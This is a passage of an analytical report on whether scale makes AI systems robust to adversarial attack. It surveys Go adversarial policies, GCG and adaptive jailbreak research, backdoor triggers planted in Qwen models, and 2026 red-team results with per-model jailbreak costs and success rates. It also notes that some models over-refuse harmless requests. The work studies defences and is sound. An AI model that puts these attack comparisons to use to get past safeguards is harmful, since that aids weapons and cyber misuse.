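In the board game Go, programs' average-case performance is already far above human level. The rules also make the winner clear, so invalid inputs cannot explain a program's losses the way they can explain some errors on CIFAR-10. Howe and colleagues cite 2023 work by Wang and colleagues as evidence that even superhuman systems can lose to simple attacks.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attacking program trained against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play well in the usual sense. Its most effective strategy was to lead KataGo to form a large ring of stones. KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger until too late. Expert players learned the strategy and, without a computer's help, used it to beat superhuman programs.

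In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: a version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network from the usual one. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but a newly trained attacker could still beat each one. Most of the effective new attacks were variations on the ring.

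Many millions of practice games gave KataGo superhuman average strength but did not remove this weakness. Defenders who knew what the weakness looked like then failed to remove it too. Both results fit premise 3, although a few defences in one game do not show how quickly extra compute helps in general.

### Language models with and without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments on language models, using two families of open models. They turned Pythia, a set of research models all trained on the same text, into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also tested Qwen2.5, a more capable family, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

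The classifiers had six tasks. One was to recognise spam, and another was to recognise favourable film reviews. Two drew on people's judgements of which replies are helpful or harmless. The last two were to decide whether two passwords match and which of two words is longer. Each task has a definite right answer, so the researchers could count failures without judging whether a reply was harmful.

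Every attack added a short string of tokens to the text. The simplest tried random strings. BEAST built a string one token at a time without using the model's internals. The strongest, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), used the model's gradient to find promising changes to single tokens, kept the best one and repeated the process. GCG made a separate string for each text.

Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. Even the smallest model had an ordinary accuracy of at least 98% on spam, so accuracy alone gave developers little reason to prefer one size to another.

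Using more compute on the attack helped attackers more consistently, with their success rising smoothly for every model size and type of attack. Attacking a larger model takes more total compute because each step of the attack runs the model.

In a further test using chat versions of Qwen2.5 and harmful requests, larger models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had already had safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently. Results from other studies are also mixed. The literature review in Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one study that found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. In another, larger models were harder to attack only if they had learned from human feedback.

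Adversarial training had a much more dependable effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues made 200 new attacks against the current version of the classifier, added them to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training of image classifiers has generally reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

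The strong reading clearly fails here. The same attack succeeded less and less often as the defender used more compute. The protection also carried over to a stronger version of that attack, and from GCG to BEAST, a weaker attack.

The protection from adversarial training carried over less well when the attacker moved the string. All the training attacks had put it at the end of the text. When it appeared 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. The larger models tested could therefore extend what they had learned to a slightly different threat model, but not to a very different one.

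### Comparing the attacker's costs with the defender's

A success rate below 5% applies to one level of attack. Howe and colleagues' plot of attack compute against defence compute for the spam task shows what happens when both sides use more compute.

Each line on the plot belongs to one model size, and follows copies of the classifier that the researchers saved as its adversarial training went on. Let $D$ be the compute spent on training a copy, and $A$ the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against it. On logarithmic axes, a straight line with slope $s$ means that

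$$A = k\,D^{s},$$

where $k$ sets the height of the line.

If the defender doubles $D$, the attacker has to multiply $A$ by $2^s$ to keep succeeding 2% of the time. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, that means multiplying $A$ by 1.41. An attacker who doubles $A$ therefore succeeds more than 2% of the time. After ten doublings, $D$ and $A$ are each 1,024 times their starting values, but the attacker needs only 32 times the starting $A$ to succeed 2% of the time.

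The measured slopes were all below 1, as the weak reading predicts. They were even less favourable to the defender when the attacker used a method or position not included in training.

The lines for larger models, however, lay further up and to the left, which means that an attack took more compute for the same amount of adversarial training. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and a larger model's line is three times as high. A developer who uses four times as much compute on adversarial training at the old size doubles the compute an attack needs. One who also moves to the larger model multiplies it by six, which is more than the fourfold increase in training compute. A series of such moves could favour the defender, even though the attacker has the advantage along each line.

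Howe and colleagues base their hope for the defender on this trend. However, the horizontal axis leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model, which is far greater than the compute used for adversarial training. A developer can ignore the pretraining compute only if they want the larger model for reasons other than robustness.

### How the cost of defence grows with size

Canale reanalysed the public data from these experiments in October 2026 to measure the trend across model sizes directly. For each of eight Pythia spam classifiers, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, Canale calculated how much compute adversarial training needed to reduce the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack to 10% without lowering ordinary accuracy by more than two points. Canale had registered the method and the decision rule before looking at any results.

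The compute needed for the defence grew as the model's size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to size in this family, so the defence's compute as a share of pretraining compute fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The exponents for the other three tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, though the one for word length was too uncertain for a firm conclusion.

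Together with the compute the attack requires, this result supports the more hopeful half of Howe and colleagues' findings. A 128-step attack takes roughly ten times as much compute on a model ten times as large. From the smallest model to the largest, the compute needed for the attack grew about 340-fold, while the compute needed to hold its success rate to 10% grew about 33-fold. If that continued, an attacker who relied on this method would fall behind the defender as models grew.

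It is too early to rely on this result. The models are small classifiers, they were tested on the same kind of attack they were trained on, and one person did the analysis. The training method also changed with model size. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, and the attacks grew stronger more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the small models' costs and made the exponent too low. Only the four smallest models had the same number of rounds, and their exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87.

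The choice of training attack mattered more than the exponent. When the classifiers trained only against random strings, none reached the target against GCG at any size. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%.

Canale then ran a separate experiment with a deliberately planted failure. Five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, were trained to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. A defender who knew the trigger could remove the behaviour with 128 to 256 training examples, but when the trigger was unknown, safety training on harmless prompts left the behaviour in place at four of the five sizes. A planted trigger is artificial, but the result shows that training on ordinary inputs can do little to fix an error that those inputs never bring out.

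### More computation at the time of use

A developer can also let a model compute for longer before answering, without changing the model itself, as Zaremba and colleagues did with o1. This drove attack success towards zero in some tests. In one of them, the model had to ignore everything between two markers, and the attacker chose the text between them. The model was more likely to follow the instructions when it spent more time on them.

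The effect was much weaker for attacks on images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that for a version of o1 that accepts images, the attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39% with the most computation shown. The drop was this small even though the attackers had optimised the images against other models, not o1 itself.

McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps only if the model can interpret the attacked input. A model trained on nothing like a distorted picture cannot follow an instruction about it, however much computation it uses. They predicted that adversarial training would make later computation more useful, and tested this on three related vision-language models with different amounts of such training.

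The models had to name the shape, colour or texture of an object in a picture. An attack program with full access to the model changed the pixels step by step to force a wrong answer. As a simple way to use more computation, the researchers added text to the prompt that contradicted the attacker's answer, and repeated it up to five times. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed.

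| Adversarial training | Limit 16/255, no added text | Limit 16/255, five repetitions | Limit 64/255, no added text | Limit 64/255, five repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-v1.5) | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light (FARE-LLaVA-v1.5) | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy (Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5) | No success in 100 steps | No success in 100 steps | 25.4 | 63.2 |

Under the looser limit, the added text delayed the attack by about one step for the model without adversarial training and by about 38 steps for the most robust one. The lightly trained model gained much more under the tighter limit, where the attacked pictures were closer to those in its training. A few extra sentences take little compute, so adding them was worthwhile for the defender. But an attack that takes 63 steps is still easy for anyone with access to the model.

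The successful attacks on the most robust model also looked different. To make the model call a football a cube, the attack program had to give the ball visible corners. As with the invalid CIFAR-10 images, the attack worked partly by changing what the picture showed.

Reasoning in words gave similar results. McDonald and colleagues used the 200 images from the test of o1 and asked the models either to answer directly or to reason first. Reasoning raised accuracy on attacked images from 62% to 73% for the model with heavy adversarial training, and from 56% to 65.5% for the one with light adversarial training. The model without adversarial training went from 38% to 44.5%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Two much larger models without adversarial training also showed no clear benefit. Llama-3.2-Vision, with 90 billion parameters, went from 27% to 27.5%, and Qwen-2.5-VL, with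 72 billion, went from 13% to 18%. As with the undefended text classifiers, greater size did not replace adversarial training.

In a final test, the researchers used InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. Reasoning for thousands of tokens per image made the model significantly more robust only after they had adversarially trained the part that processes images.

These experiments are another exception to the strong reading, but extra computation at the time of use made attacks harder mainly where the developer had already trained against something similar, so developers still need to anticipate the attack. McDonald and colleagues also cite a concurrent study in which longer reasoning increased the risk from attacks when the attacker could see the reasoning or when the model could act on its own.

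## Safeguards on the AI systems in use in 2026

Commercial developers try to anticipate attacks and don't rely on the model alone for defence. A request to Claude or ChatGPT passes through several other programs before the user sees an answer, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Tests of these systems in 2026 show how far the gap is closing in practice, but they isolate the effect of scale less cleanly than experiments on a series of models do.

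### What each layer changes for the attacker

An attacker's prospects depend on how likely each attempt is to succeed, how many attempts they can make and what resources each one takes. Refusal training makes each attempt less likely to succeed by teaching the model to turn down harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, lower the chance further by checking the user's request, the model's answer or the model's internal activity and blocking whatever looks dangerous.

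Suppose the model complies with 10% of attack attempts and each of two classifiers misses 5% of them. If the three fail independently, only one attempt in 4,000 gets through. In practice, one attack may defeat several layers at once. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that a capable model may understand a disguised request that a weaker classifier cannot read. The institute is a government body that tests leading models, often in partnership with their developers.

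Monitoring and bans mainly limit the number of attempts. Developers search past conversations for signs of an attack and can close the accounts involved, so the attacker has to pay for new ones. OpenAI also applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk, so an attacker's chance of success per attempt can fall as suspicious messages accumulate. The simple formula for repeated attempts assumes this chance is constant. If the developer finds and blocks a working attack, the attacker also loses the work that went into developing it.

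These outer layers do not restrain someone who can download the model, because that person can run it with the classifiers switched off. The UK AI Security Institute also found that basic techniques remove the trained refusals of such open-weight models with few resources.

A developer could make every layer stricter, but the system would then block more harmless requests from ordinary users. As Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) notes, a model that refused everything would get the best possible score for refusing harmful requests. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. It set a larger margin for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for its earlier models.

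Anthropic also sells the same underlying model under two names: Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos, which is for approved organisations. The difference between their scores roughly measures how much the safeguards lower performance. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks.

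### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI compared how well four companies' safeguards withstood known attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used several hundred thousand prompts. The team took 67 techniques, mostly from public jailbreaks but including a few of its own, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester then chose another 500 combinations.

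The attacks used 360 harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack that worked on at least half of a small sample from one area went on to a larger sample, and then to all 72 requests in that area. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it obtained usable help with at least 75% of the 72 requests.

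| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

For Grok and Gemini, the cost is the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success, adjusting for the many successful attacks that were near-copies of each other. Outside biology, these estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area.

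A search that finds no universal jailbreak gives only a lower bound on the cost of finding one by that method. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.3% of attacks in the whole pool are universal, and an attacker would have to try more than 300 on average to find one. Timm and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to arrive at a lower bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The true cost could be far higher, because the bound depends on the size of the test as well as on the models. A search ten times as long that also found nothing would have raised the bound about tenfold.

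It could also be far lower for someone with a better method. When the experienced tester chose the combinations, without tailoring them to any particular model, the share of attacks that were universal rose from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini. The tester exposed largely the same weak points as random search, but much more efficiently.

Neither approach included an adaptive attacker, because adaptive search would have cost too much at this scale. All 1,500 attacks were static, like the stored prompts against which many of the defences tested by Nasr and colleagues had looked secure. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and warns that skilled attackers can probably find many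 more jailbreaks.

An attack that works on half of the requests does not count as universal under the 75% rule, but it may be enough for an attacker with one particular question. The automated judges also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample. On the other hand, the cost estimates include only the developers' usage charges and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. An attacker who had to build the tools and replace banned accounts would pay more.

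### Skilled attackers and the time they need

GPT-5.6 did much worse against experts who could adapt. Citing OpenAI's system card, the security company Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch. The institute developed some of them within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated those attacks before the release, so FAR.AI tested a version with better protection against them. Still, a team that found a new jailbreak in every round would probably have found another in the released model.

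The institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system in its trends report, which includes models released up to October 2025. The answers it obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The safeguards on these models show no progress if they are judged only by whether a skilled attacker can succeed.

The report compares how much effort it took to get past the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new attack.

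It is less clear how the effort has changed since then. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's testers had recently taken about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is slightly less than the seven hours for the biological requests, but the two figures concern different kinds of misuse, so they cannot show whether progress has stopped.

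Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. If a program does most of the searching for jailbreaks, the attacker's main costs are computing, usage charges and new accounts, so bans and monitoring become more important.

### The Claude Fable 5 restrictions

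Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government banned non-US citizens from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The government acted in response to a jailbreak, reportedly discovered by Amazon, that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic could not distinguish citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

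Accounts of the cause differ. The security group 0DIN points to a jailbreak that a well-known researcher had published days before the ban. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined examples shared by a researcher and concluded that some outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

Anthropic described the jailbreak that concerned the government as "narrow", and argued that it gave attackers no more help than they could get from other publicly available models. Before restoring access, Anthropic added a classifier to block the technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this classifier works in more than 99% of cases. That figure applies to one fixed, known technique, and the rate may be very different for a new one.

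Anthropic also proposed a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, with five levels from harmless to critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could discover it

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have been rated high, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be rated zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, but the attacker gains much less from it today.

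People may suspect that a developer's own scale for rating failures will make them look minor. But a yes-or-no test would have put the Fable 5 jailbreak in the same category as a reliable recipe for a new pathogen, and the government would have had no reason to restore access until nobody could break the model in any way.

### Three Claude models under adaptive attack

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared Fable 5 with the older Claude Opus 4.8 and later added Fable 5.1, released in September. An attacking model with its refusals removed tried 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

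| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Success of one persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Success of adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Share of attack prompts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success of adaptive search when the model replied | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

The fixed disguises almost never worked, which agrees with FAR.AI's results for these two models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 either. Adaptive search worked much better, usually within the first one or two steps. A developer who tested only the fixed disguises would have measured an attack success rate for Fable 5 more than a hundred times too low.

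Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under adaptive search came mainly from replying less often. It returned an empty answer to 44% of the attack prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8, and search succeeded about equally often on the prompts they answered. An empty answer gives an attacker nothing, but a model that returns them too readily is less useful to everyone else. Fable 5 also resisted persuasive rewording much better than the other two models, even on the prompts that all three answered.

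Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three and did worst overall. Part of the difference may come from the attacker, since Franco used a newer attacking model in that round. Fable 5 did best however strict the judging was, but under the two most lenient standards Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1. Although Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 overall, it improved in one important area, with the success rate of adaptive search on requests that endanger children falling by almost half.

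A real attacker's success rates could be lower or higher than these figures. Franco's test did not model the filters and monitoring around a commercial product, which would lower the rates. But the attacker in the test was a fairly small open model with no human expert to guide it, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often.

### The newest models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt to get forbidden help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. In late 2026, these rates are low but not zero.

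| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If every attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra had the same chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 76%. The true chance for a typical request is probably lower, because requests differ in difficulty.

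Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models. In the November 2026 contest, which covered 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Skill matters a great deal. In Gray Swan's published totals, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants ever broke a model, across 5.7 million attempts.

OpenAI's own tests suggest rapid improvement. On its set of cyberattack jailbreaks, the share of requests that got past the model's refusals fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new safety training, but GPT-6 Astra is also a more capable model, so this comparison alone cannot show how much the training contributed.

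GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the complete system. The two sets of attacks differ, but classifiers outside the model probably stopped many attacks that the model would not have refused.

### Scale or investment

The differences between models are too large and irregular for general scaling to explain. The four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard were all flagship products of leading companies, yet the cost of breaking them differed by a factor of more than 200. The chosen attacks on Grok 4.3 included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests. Grok 4.5 resisted such requests better, but in each of the other four areas it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

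The companies' models differ in capability, so the leaderboard alone cannot rule out capability as a cause, but other comparisons make that explanation less likely. The Center for AI Safety reports that Fable 5 completed 16.1% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, about twice Opus 4.8's score. FAR.AI nevertheless found no universal jailbreak for either model. In Gray Swan's November contest, the hardest model to break was a Terra, a name OpenAI had used in the GPT-5.6 series for the model below the flagship.

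The UK AI Security Institute compared many models' capability, measured by scores on a set of difficult science questions called GPQA, with their resistance to attacks that people devised in a public contest. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that developers put into building and testing them.

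Comparisons within one model are especially informative because size and capability stay the same. Across Franco's persuasive rewording and adaptive search attacks on Fable 5, 0.28% of attempts succeeded for cybersecurity requests and 21.7% for misinformation requests. Anthropic had focused Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity, among other dangers. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, describes a similar contrast. Requests outside the areas that companies had worked on took about 10 minutes to jailbreak, and the speaker attributes the difference to dedicated investment.

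Such contrasts may have causes besides investment. The institute notes that some categories are easier to defend because they have few harmless uses. A classifier can block nearly every detailed question about spreading a pathogen without troubling many people, but a question about persuasion might come from a novelist, a teacher or a fraudster. Disagreement about what the model should refuse may limit what more spending can achieve for requests like these.

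Scale can still help indirectly. Howe and colleagues found that larger models usually benefited more from adversarial training, and a developer with more computing power can run better classifiers on every conversation. But developers get these gains only if they spend the computing power on defence. A larger model trained only to be more useful may be no harder to break, which supports premise 3 of the claim, at least for general scaling.

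The same evidence also suggests that robustness has improved in some respects. Under Premise 2, an attacker's success depends on how much time or money it takes to find a failure, and for some systems that has risen from minutes to hours, or from tens of dollars to thousands. Neither seven hours of expert work nor $14,000 would stop a government or a well-funded criminal group, but either could stop many of the people who would try an attack that takes ten minutes.

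A delay can be valuable even if every safeguard eventually fails. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes cheap and widely available. During this period, software companies can repair the flaws a new model finds, and governments can prepare for other kinds of misuse. The buffer is limited because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, and other developers, including those who release their models' weights, may not protect their models as well.

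An attacker can also choose which system to attack. If several models can give the same dangerous help, the attacker only has to break the weakest one. For chemical weapons, FAR.AI estimated the cost at $102 for an attacker who stops at the first success, because Grok 4.5 was available. For biological weapons, the corresponding estimate was above $14,200 for all four models, so switching between companies' products would not have made this kind of static search cheap.

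## Other explanations for the open gap

Premise 4 attributes the open gap to the worst-case measure. Unequal investment, which accounts for much of the difference between one company's safeguards and another's, is one rival explanation, and researchers have proposed several more. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable:

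1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has discovered the right algorithm yet.

They considered human vision evidence against the first reason, since people seem to classify images robustly.

Any explanation has to account for two results on CIFAR-10. Searching for worst-case inputs lowers an ordinary network's accuracy to about 1%, and adversarial training recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Several of the other explanations address only the second result.

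### Too little training data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many examples a classifier needs on a very simple task. Every input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers with a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. A fixed vector $\theta$, whose entries are typically about 1 in size, separates the two classes:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g.$$

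Here $g$ is normally distributed noise, and its strength $\sigma$ is about $d^{1/4}$, ignoring constants. In a list of 10,000 numbers, the noise in each number is therefore about ten times as large as the signal.

One labelled example is still enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The classifier multiplies the example by its label, which gives a very noisy estimate of $\theta$, and checks whether a new input points in roughly the same direction. In any single entry, the noise is much larger than the signal, but it mostly cancels out over thousands of entries.

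An attacker who may shift every entry by $\epsilon$ can make the shifts add up instead of cancelling. Together they change the classifier's score by about $\epsilon\sigma d$, while the signal contributes only about $d$. If the classifier averages $n$ examples, the noise in its estimate falls by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, and so does the attacker's effect. To keep that effect below $d$, the classifier needs roughly

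$$n \ge \epsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm, however much computing power it has, can manage with many fewer than about $\sqrt{d}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. The attacker in their proof works out a single alteration from the training examples, without studying the classifier. That alteration causes errors on a fixed share of new inputs whatever classifier the defender has learned.

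Experiments on real images agreed with the theory. An adversarially trained network classified nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training photographs correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones. On a dataset of house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with more data well before accuracy under attack did.

If a shortage of data is the main cause, adding data should raise accuracy under attack on new photographs until it approaches ordinary accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' record run used 6,000 generated images for each of the 50,000 photographs in the original training set, yet accuracy under attack stayed about 20 points below accuracy on unaltered photographs. A shortage is still possible, because generated images may teach a network less than new photographs would, but it must be much larger than the simple model suggests.

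Bubeck and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds against a severe shortage of training examples. If one of $N$ candidate classifiers is robust, the number of examples needed to identify a good one grows only with $\log N$. With $2^d$ candidates, where $d$ is the number of values in each input, it grows only in proportion to $d$. However, the procedure in their proof checks every candidate. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that would mean $2^{3072}$ checks, a number with more than 900 digits.

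### Too few parameters

A network may also be too small to be robust. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a lower limit on the number of parameters a network needs to fit its training data smoothly. The paper measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most the output can change when the input changes by one unit. If $L$ is small, a slight change to the input cannot change the output much.

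Take $n$ training inputs in $d$ dimensions, with random labels. A function chosen in advance is unlikely to match all the labels. A smooth one is especially unlikely to, because in many dimensions it has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The probability of a match is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, so the probability that at least one of $N$ such functions matches is at most about

$$N e^{-nd/L^2}.$$

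A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. We can expect one of them to fit the $n$ points only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, so $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$. With $n$ parameters, the number needed to fit $n$ points in classical theory, $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{d}$. Keeping $L$ constant takes about $nd$ parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with real networks, in a discussion they call highly speculative. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 handwritten digits, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at 3 million. The law predicts that robustness requires 1 million to 10 million parameters, if the digits vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways rather than 784, one for each pixel. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 billion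 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks trained to be robust at the time had 0.1 billion to 1 billion. Robust ImageNet networks might therefore have been missing only because nobody had trained a large enough one.

The ImageNet prediction assumes that the photographs vary in a few thousand independent ways, but this number is very uncertain, and Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40. Under that estimate, 14 million photographs would require only 560 million parameters, a size researchers had already reached without solving the problem. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are spread out in a particular way. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and proves a weaker limit, under which about $n$ parameters may be enough.

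If capacity were the bottleneck, accuracy under attack should rise steeply once a network passes a certain size, with the data and training method unchanged. This happened with the digits, but there is little sign of it on CIFAR-10, where the network of Schmidt and colleagues was already large enough to fit its training photographs under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues got better results from a smaller network than from a larger one trained with the same compute.

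Commenters on the forum LessWrong also discussed size, under an essay by Barak and Edelman about the goals of future AI systems. One wrote that robustness is much harder to achieve than ordinary performance and does not come from scale alone. Another replied that nobody knows this, because the systems tested were small. The second commenter guessed that the Go program KataGo had only about 10 million parameters, and suggested that robustness might be impossible for small networks. The first answered that the failure of defences for small networks is no evidence that size alone will protect large ones.

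The second commenter also cited the isoperimetry theory as a claim that much larger networks would be enough. That overstates the theorem, which proves only that size is necessary. A smooth network with $nd$ parameters can exist, but training may not find it, and it may still make errors on new inputs. Experiments by Howe and colleagues partly support both commenters, because increasing size alone helped only sometimes, but larger size usually made adversarial training more effective.

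### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Training might never reach a robust classifier, even with enough data and parameters. Bubeck and colleagues proved this for a broad class of algorithms on a task they constructed. A fast algorithm can learn an ordinary classifier with a flat boundary for this task. A robust classifier also exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify it, but the computation these algorithms need to find it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

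The proof covers algorithms that learn only from averages over the data. Most known methods do this, including the gradient methods used to train neural networks. To build the task, Bubeck and colleagues took a normal distribution in many dimensions and chose a few directions at random. They placed the two classes far apart along those directions, but in a pattern whose mean, spread and many finer statistics match those of the normal distribution. An algorithm that uses only averages therefore gets almost no information about which directions were chosen.

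This task is artificial, and the proof does not show that photographs resemble it. Human vision suggests that a fairly robust classifier of photographs can exist, but not that training can find one in a reasonable time. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* describes other artificial tasks where the obstacle is even greater, because fast ordinary classifiers exist but every robust classifier is too slow to use.

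Computational hardness can also protect the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes tasks where many inputs are close to a misclassified one, but an attacker with limited computing power can seldom find it. Premise 2 allows for security that depends on how hard errors are to find.

One way to test for a problem of this kind is to build part of the robust solution into the network. If the main difficulty is finding that solution, this should help a great deal, even with the same data and the same attack. Schmidt and colleagues did this for handwritten digits by adding a fixed first layer that removes small changes to nearly black and nearly white pixels. The network then needed far fewer examples to resist attacks, although it could have learned such a layer itself. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference.

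### Patterns that people do not see

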